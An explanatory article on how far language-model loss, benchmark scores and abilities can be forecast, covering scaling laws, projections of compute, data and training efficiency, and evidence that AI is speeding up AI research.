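# How far the abilities of language models can be forecast as data and computing power grow

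## What a forecast of a language model predicts, and why it is hard

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, as are programs that write software from written instructions. Forecasting a language model means estimating, before it exists, how well it will predict text and what people will be able to do with it. Developers can often estimate the prediction error from inexpensive experiments with small models, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to forecast which problems the model will solve.

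### How developers make a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Given a text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To generate text, the surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

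A model's parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable. After pretraining, a model tends to continue an instruction as if it were the opening of a document, instead of carrying it out. Developers address this in post-training, which covers everything they do afterwards to make the model useful. Post-training includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

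A model from late 2026 illustrates the proportions. The K2 Team, at the Institute of Foundation Models of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published its full training records with *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its flagship model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them to process each token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued the same training in a middle stage on another 1.9 trillion that were more carefully chosen and richer in long documents and reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to make five specialised versions, for tasks such as search and tool use, merged these into one model, and trained it on demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

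Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so the flagship's pretraining took about 6 × 23 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to write, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, roughly fifty times as much.

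### Loss and benchmarks

Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Suppose a text so far runs "She put the kettle on and made a pot of", and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8, "coffee" 0.1 and "soup" 0.001. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. If the writer went on with "tea", the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. With "coffee" it is 2.30, and with "soup" 6.91. Over a text of n tokens, with pᵢ the probability that the model gave to the i-th actual token,

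loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A model that gave equal probability to each of the 250,624 tokens in the K2 flagship's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 250,624, about 12.4. The flagship's loss averaged 0.98 over the last thousand steps of pretraining, the same as that of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.38.

A forecast of loss has to specify the text on which the loss is measured, because some texts are harder to predict than others. Towards the end of the first phase of pretraining, the flagship's loss was 0.88. The team then changed the mix of texts, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the first hundred steps of the new phase. The two figures are not comparable because they come from different mixes of text. Forecasters usually use text that the model has not seen in training, and call the result test loss.

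A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, each with four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Benchmark scores and loss usually improve together, but a score can drop while the loss stays steady. When the K2 Team trained a small model with 3.7 billion parameters, the model's score on a harder version of MMLU fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by about 15, without a spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. One dip in one small model is little evidence of how often this happens.

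### Five things a forecast can be about

Someone who asks how good the next models will be may mean any of five quantities. Each needs its own forecasting method, and they are listed below roughly from easiest to hardest to forecast.

Loss is the easiest property of a language model to forecast. The developer chooses the size of the model, the data and the compute, trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses (a scaling law) and extends it to the larger model. This relies on loss following a regular pattern across model sizes. The K2 Team trained four models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens, and divided each model's loss by its final value. The four curves nearly coincided, although the division guarantees only that they meet at the end.

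Forecasting the score on one task also requires estimating how loss or compute relates to the share of correct answers, and that relationship differs from task to task. Over the four steps of the flagship's middle stage, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 70.7% to 84.9%, while its MMLU score rose only from 89.1% to 89.5%. The same training produced both changes, and no single figure for loss could have predicted both. Forecasters fit a separate curve for each task.

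Overall ability summarizes scores on many benchmarks, sometimes as a single number called a capability index. In one respect it is easier to forecast than a single score, because an average moves more smoothly than its parts. It is still the harder forecast, because people mostly want to know about the whole field some years ahead. That depends on developers whose plans are secret and methods that nobody has invented yet, so forecasters tend to extend past trends over time. The summary also hides differences between abilities. For example, when the makers of the K2 flagship compared it with four other open models, it came first or second on most tests of coding and independent computer work but lagged in expert-level science.

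Usefulness in real work is even harder to forecast than benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may be unable to build a working application. They add that the relation between benchmark scores and practical performance is poorly understood, so even a perfect forecast of the scores would leave the practical effects highly uncertain. Evidence of usefulness has to come from trials with people doing their actual jobs and from records of how firms use the models.

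Predicting when a model will reach a milestone involves all the uncertainties above, plus uncertainty about how fast training compute will grow. Suppose a forecaster expects an ability to appear with more training compute, but can only narrow the amount needed to a range whose top is 100 times its bottom. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, crossing the range would take ln 100 / ln 5 years, or just under three. If compute only doubled each year, it would take more than six and a half years. People also have to agree on what counts as reaching the milestone.

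### How researchers first described the problem

The contrast between steady gains in average performance and surprising abilities became a theme soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss the model on 14 October that year, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text, compared with 1.5 billion and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. The two were otherwise much alike, yet GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. One participant said that the growth of ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". The paper also says that nobody can anticipate everything GPT-3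 might do, because users can type in anything. It lists as an open question whether scale alone would bring common sense or causal reasoning.

A year after these remarks at a meeting, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed them into a thesis with data in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that general performance scales smoothly, while a specific ability can appear abruptly. Test loss on a broad range of text falls predictably as developers increase parameters, data and compute in proportion, and lower loss goes along, on average, with better results on many tasks. Their best-known example of an abrupt change is GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions of the model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175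 billion, got 80%. Anyone who extrapolated from only the smaller versions would have predicted a score near zero for the full model.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its performance on one task jumps, because that task may be a tiny part of the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. As an invented example, suppose that answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million of the text, and that a model goes from guessing among a thousand numbers (a loss of 6.9) to near certainty (a loss of almost 0). Learning to add would then lower its average loss by only about 0.000007, which is too little to notice on a graph.

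The evidence is limited because the group chose its cases to illustrate the point. The arithmetic data include no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they cannot show how steep the rise was. The group relied only on its own experience to judge that such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. Researchers have since disputed how much of the suddenness comes from how the tasks are scored.

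A separate difficulty is that an ability can go unnoticed after the model exists. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues gave models of increasing size short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and had them predict who would reoffend. Accuracy rose with size to 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, and the models showed a similar racial bias. The researchers thought that nobody should use a language model for this. The models had not been built for the task, so without the experiment the ability would have grown unobserved.

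*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) restates, for lawmakers and scholars outside the field, the contrast between predictable overall performance and unpredictable specific abilities. GPT-4's developers accurately forecast a key overall measure of its performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. But a laboratory that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can count on valuable new abilities without knowing which ones. GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples seems to have been discovered only after training, and its ability to solve harder problems by writing out the steps was discovered several months after the public had access to it. Bowman also cites BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 tasks, on which overall performance tends to rise with scale, while performance on individual tasks may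 improve gradually, jump, stay flat, fluctuate or even get worse.

All three publications hold that average performance improves smoothly as developers scale up parameters, data and compute together, but that the scale at which some abilities appear cannot be predicted from that average. Many other abilities improve gradually. The publications are not fully independent, since Jack Clark and Deep Ganguli helped write both of the earlier ones, and Bowman, who worked partly at Anthropic, drew on the second. The view has since spread well beyond this group. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still held that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific abilities will emerge, though they noted disagreement over how unpredictable leaps in ability are.

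### Why people want forecasts all the same

Developers, safety testers and legislators all have to prepare for a model's abilities before the model exists. Developers commit money first, before seeing any result. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1–10 billion projected for the next generation. A forecast of average performance is very useful for this decision because, as Ganguli and colleagues observed, it lets a company weigh a known cost against a fairly predictable return. It helps safety testers less, because they need to know about particular abilities. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon takes specialists and time to prepare, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help. Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call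 an evidence dilemma. They may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, but harm may occur before they have conclusive data.

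## Projecting compute, data and training efficiency

To forecast a future model's abilities, forecasters first estimate the compute and text that will be used to train it, and how efficiently its developers' methods will use both. They usually measure how fast each input has grown, extend that rate by a year or two, and check whether anything will stop that growth. Compute is the easiest to project because chips and data centers are hard to hide. Efficiency is the hardest, and it has become harder to project now that AI does part of the research.

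### Compute

The previous section used a growth rate of about fivefold a year for the compute in the largest training runs. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), which draws on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, gives nearly the same rate, since doubling every five months multiplies compute by about 5.3 in a year. Leading developers rarely publish the compute used for their newest models, so the most recent part of this trend is based on estimates.

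Hardware provides a check. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, tracks chip sales and data centres and measures their capacity in H100 equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates the growth of all available capacity since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) covers only the chips sold in each quarter, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) covers total capacity over a single year.

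| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | about 5× | 5 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| All AI chips, since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3× | 7 months |
| All AI chips, over one year (Li) | 2.6× | 9 months |
| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 (You) | 2.5× | 9 months |

Projections depend heavily on which period's growth rate is extended. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Extending that rate for two years would have predicted a 36-fold rise, while the rate since then gives about a sixfold rise over the same length of time. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest chips, Rubin,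 in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If sales pick up once Rubin is included, the slowdown was a temporary one between chip generations.

The largest training runs have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because they started as a tiny share of it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed for 100 days, it performs 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 chips. The world had the equivalent of over 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so this run would use about 0.2% of them.

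Total compute across the industry is a poor guide to how much goes into any one model, because many companies share the chips and each divides its own among experiments, training and serving customers. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (You, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to running models for users and $5 billion to research and training. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. A company that divides its compute this way could double its next training run by postponing experiments, without buying more chips, or shrink the run to serve more customers. Reinforcement learning takes a further share, which a later section covers.

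Total computing capacity is not a reliable measure of how much use people can get from the chips. Li found that the capacity to run agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

The largest single site sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. On the same assumptions, it could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If the largest run took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, which Colossus 2 could perform within 100 days, and 1.25 × 10²⁸ in 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. It could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, so the 2028 run would occupy the whole site for more than three months.

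The same list contains an early sign of slowing. No site on it passes Colossus 2 before October 2027, although the record had been doubling every seven months. Extending the trend since 2024 gives about 5 million H100 equivalents for January 2028, well above Hyperion's 3.7 million. The list may be missing projects, and developers can train across several sites, train for longer or use less precise arithmetic. But a forecaster who assumes fivefold growth through 2028 should be able to say which of these will make up the difference.

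Money could stop the growth sooner. The previous section put the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million. If chips deliver 40% more compute per dollar each year (an assumed figure), fivefold annual growth in compute multiplies that cost by about 3.6 each year, to $6.4 billion after two years and $23 billion after three. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

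AI revenue has so far grown fast enough to keep investors interested. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculated that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. A fall in revenue growth would probably affect training budgets a year or so later, so revenue is worth tracking alongside chip sales.

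Power is slower to expand, because connecting a large site to the grid can take years. The 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. At that rate Hyperion would need about 2.5 gigawatts, or less if its chips are more efficient. According to Space War, the power that training requires doubles about once a year. If compute grows fivefold while power doubles, more efficient chips and longer runs have to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. A forecaster can look up a site's planned power and estimate the compute it could support.

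### Data

According to Space War, the datasets used to train language models have grown 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. The supply of public text, unlike that of chips, does not grow to meet demand. In *Will we run out of data?*, first published in 2022 and revised in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated this supply from the size of the indexed web. They removed text too poor to train on and adjusted upwards because developers can use good text more than once. Their revised estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and they expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032.

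The date can be recalculated from a newer starting point, the 22 trillion tokens used to train the K2 Team's smaller models. If datasets grow 2.8-fold a year, developers will reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens after ln(300/22) / ln 2.8, or about two and a half years. They will reach the low estimate after a year and a half and the high one after three years and eight months. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock moves the date by little more than two years, so the growth rate deserves as much attention as the size of the web when estimating the date. The starting point is uncertain too, because the leading companies keep the size of their datasets secret and may already be well past 22 trillion tokens.

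A later estimate of the stock is larger and much less certain. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also counts images, audio and video, and puts the total at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much a model learns from a minute of video compared with a page of text.

Repetition stretches the supply. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and varied how often each saw the same text. Up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, and after that each pass added less. They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

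D′ = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)),

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. With four passes R is 3, and D′ comes to 3.7 U, so little is lost. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 U. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for a few passes, so multiplying it by four would count the repetition twice.

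These experiments left open whether a developer with spare compute could do better by changing how the model is trained. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using only 200 million tokens. When they only repeated the text and enlarged the model, it eventually memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Weight decay holds a model's parameters close to zero, which discourages memorising. By their estimate, the combination could reach the same loss as the standard recipe with about a fifth of the text.

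If that result held at full scale, running out of fresh text would slow progress far less than one would expect from the date alone. But 200 million tokens is about a hundred-thousandth of what the K2 Team used, so this is a very large extrapolation. Developers can tell when repetition has stopped helping, because loss on the training text keeps falling while loss on unseen text levels off or rises.

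Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, can help a model learn more from the same sources. The Chinese company Moonshot reported a test of this in *Kimi K2* (2025), a paper about a model unrelated to K2-Horizon. Moonshot trained an early version of its model on factual text and then asked it short factual questions. The model got about 24% right after ten passes over the original text, and about 29% after one pass over each of ten versions rewritten by another model. The rewriting added no facts, but the variety evidently helped the model learn the facts in the original.

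Kang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), found that with larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural web text could reach a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained successive models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the later models lost the rarer kinds of text and finally produced nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that this degradation does not happen if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it.

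Synthetic data adds the most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A model can write a thousand attempts at a problem, and the developer can keep the few that pass, which are better than what the model usually writes. No program can check in this way what happened in a town last week or how a particular factory works, and a model cannot supply facts that neither its training text nor its tools contain. It therefore makes sense for a forecast to assume a larger effective supply of data for mathematics and code than for knowledge of the world, and not to treat a synthetic token as equal to a token of fresh text.

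### Training efficiency

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Forecasters combine the amount of compute and the efficiency of the methods into one measure, called effective compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines gains in this measure in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The gain between an older and a newer model is the factor by which a team would have had to increase compute to match the newer model with the older methods, given about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale. For example, if the newer model used twice as much compute, and its methods needed half as much compute for the same result, the gain is 2 × 2 = 4.

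Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on one scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (a later section explains how). They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much ability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, called LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in one family share the same methods and data, so differences between them should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. Each year, then, developers needed about six times less compute to reach a given ability.

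Suppose a developer trains one model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and another with five times as much, 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in 2027. If training methods also become six times as efficient, effective compute grows 30-fold, so matching the 2027 model with 2026 methods would take 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k was estimated from three families of four models each. The yearly gain is about fourfold with the k from LLaMA 2 and about twentyfold with the k from LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Because compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows between 5-fold and 250-fold a year. Over two years, the highest estimate of growth is 2,500 times the lowest.

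Ability is less uncertain than these numbers suggest, because errors in k partly cancel. A small k implies an enormous gain in efficiency, but it also implies that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds little ability. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain in ability at constant compute at between 0.1 and 0.5 units, a fivefold range, with 0.3 in the middle. GPT-5 was about 0.55 units above GPT-4.5. Forecasters of ability do better to work in these units and leave effective compute out of the final answer.

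A model family's shared recipe includes its training data as well as its algorithms, so the sixfold figure already includes gains from better-chosen text. A forecast that multiplies by six and then adds a further gain for cleaner or synthetic data probably counts part of the improvement twice.

### Methods that help only at large scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency treats the two as separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that they are not. An earlier estimate was that training methods improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they knew only from other publications added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

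Gundlach and colleagues found much of the gain in training efficiency by comparing two designs at several sizes. Before 2017 language models were mostly LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a running memory. Today's models are transformers, which can use all the earlier tokens directly. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating it to the largest models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain over the period, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. This total is rough because the extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes they trained. The growth of the advantage with compute matters more for forecasting, because it means that efficiency for small models improved much more slowly than the headline figure.

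*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, such as the K2 flagship, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose this design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who discovers it at the smaller scale and then scales up will record a fourfold gain, but part of that gain came from the extra compute. Had compute stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain would have been only 1.1-fold.

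The size of this bias depends on how often developers measure efficiency gains. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. If the company instead tries the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, and the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months, which would make the bias small, but the practice is private, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

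The sixfold figure comes from years in which compute grew quickly, so it may hold while compute keeps growing at that rate. If limits on chips or money slow that growth, forecasters should lower their projections of efficiency as well as compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are the same at every scale, but said they lacked the data to test this in detail. The direct test is to train models with the old and new methods at several sizes and see whether the gap between them widens with size. Mostly only developers can do this at the sizes that matter.

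### AI that speeds up AI research

Training efficiency is the hardest of the three to project because models now help find the methods that improve it. Better models speed up research, which produces better models. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows researchers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a modest speed-up in overall progress requires a large speed-up in research. At the growth rates above, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, so doubling the pace means growing 900-fold (30 × 30) in a year. If training compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency has to improve 180-fold instead of sixfold. That is 2.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, within Cotra's own range of 2.5 to 3.

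Better methods depend on compute as well as researchers' work, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the speed of progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers would then have to get four to nine times as much done to make progress two to three times as fast with the same compute. Because the easy ideas were found first, Cotra guesses that the multiple is now around ten. Anthropic staff have informally put it at about twelve.

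Evidence from output supports a lower minimum estimate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Estimates of "more than two" and "about ten" are far apart for a quantity that feeds back on itself.

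The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on training compute, headcount and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

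Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as statistical noise. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. This means either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

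Outsiders cannot fully check the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. There is no particular reason to think METR misreported what it saw, but readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

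The history of the index also gives reason for caution. Ho and colleagues looked for sudden changes in their data and found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. They linked faster progress around April 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So progress has sped up this much before, apparently without AI doing the research. But METR's baseline starts at about the time of that earlier change, so the new doubling comes on top of the old one and is more impressive.

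On balance, the evidence favours a real acceleration at Anthropic, with AI as a substantial cause. The size of the acceleration is poorly known, and the 1.4 for all developers is a better starting point for the field than Anthropic's 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. A forecaster can consider two scenarios, one in which the present pace continues and one in which it keeps rising, and compare both with each new set of scores.

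Outsiders will probably learn late which case is right. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models are still consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model of April 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of models Anthropic had not released made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

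## Predicting a model's loss from compute and data

Once forecasters have projected compute, data and methods, they can estimate the resulting loss by extending a scaling law from small models to the planned one. This works well when all the models are trained with the same methods on the same kind of text. The forecast becomes less reliable the larger the planned model is relative to the small ones.

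### The formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the forecaster estimates from the small models:

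- E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure whether a pot of tea or a pot of coffee comes next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, and B and β work in the same way.

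If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes about 21% of the size term. The next doubling removes 21% of what is left, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the last, and none reduces E.

A program fits the formula by searching for the five constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. The search can stop at a mediocre answer, so researchers run it from many starting points and keep the best result. They can then test the formula by fitting it to all but the largest of the small models and checking how well it predicts the losses of the models left out.

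The constants apply only to one kind of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so the K2 flagship could end pretraining with a loss well below 1.69, Hoffmann's estimate of E.

### Splitting a compute budget between size and data

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget C can afford a larger model only by training it on less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula gives

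L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where a small change in N alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

and solving this together with 6ND = C gives the best size and the best amount of text:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

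If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, so a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. If β is larger than α, more of the new compute should go into making the model larger.

Putting the best N and D back into the formula leaves a simpler one that depends on compute alone:

L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β).

α and β are both a little above a third, so γ is about 0.18, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above E by about a third.

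*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, only minimises loss for a given training budget. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the rule suggests. The K2 Team, for example, trained its 3.7-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 tokens per parameter. Forecasting the loss of such a model requires the full formula with both parameters (N) and training tokens (D), because the simpler one assumes that the training budget is split between them to minimise loss.

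### Why two teams disagreed about the split

Hoffmann's team was correcting a result from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who had trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and found that loss fell smoothly with size, data and compute. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3, for example, was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

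Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a, the exponent relating the best model size to compute, in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the exam benchmark MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and predicted text better in every category of a large test collection. The researchers put more weight on benchmarks such as MMLU, because Chinchilla's much larger training data might have included some of the test text.

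The Chinchilla result showed which advice was better but did not explain why Kaplan's team had gone wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the older procedure and changed one part at a time, in over 900 training runs. They first came close to reproducing Kaplan's estimate of *a* before a correction for batch size, 0.88.

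| Procedure | Estimate of a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, repeated | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns a model's internal results into a probability for each token. Leaving it out understates the compute of the largest models in the experiment by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Warmup is the start of training, when the developer gradually raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan's team used the same warmup length for every model. For the smallest models, the warmup was longer than the whole of the best run, so these models needed extra text to get past it. Hoffmann's team had blamed the way the learning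 rate fell later in training, but Porian and colleagues found that this mattered little.

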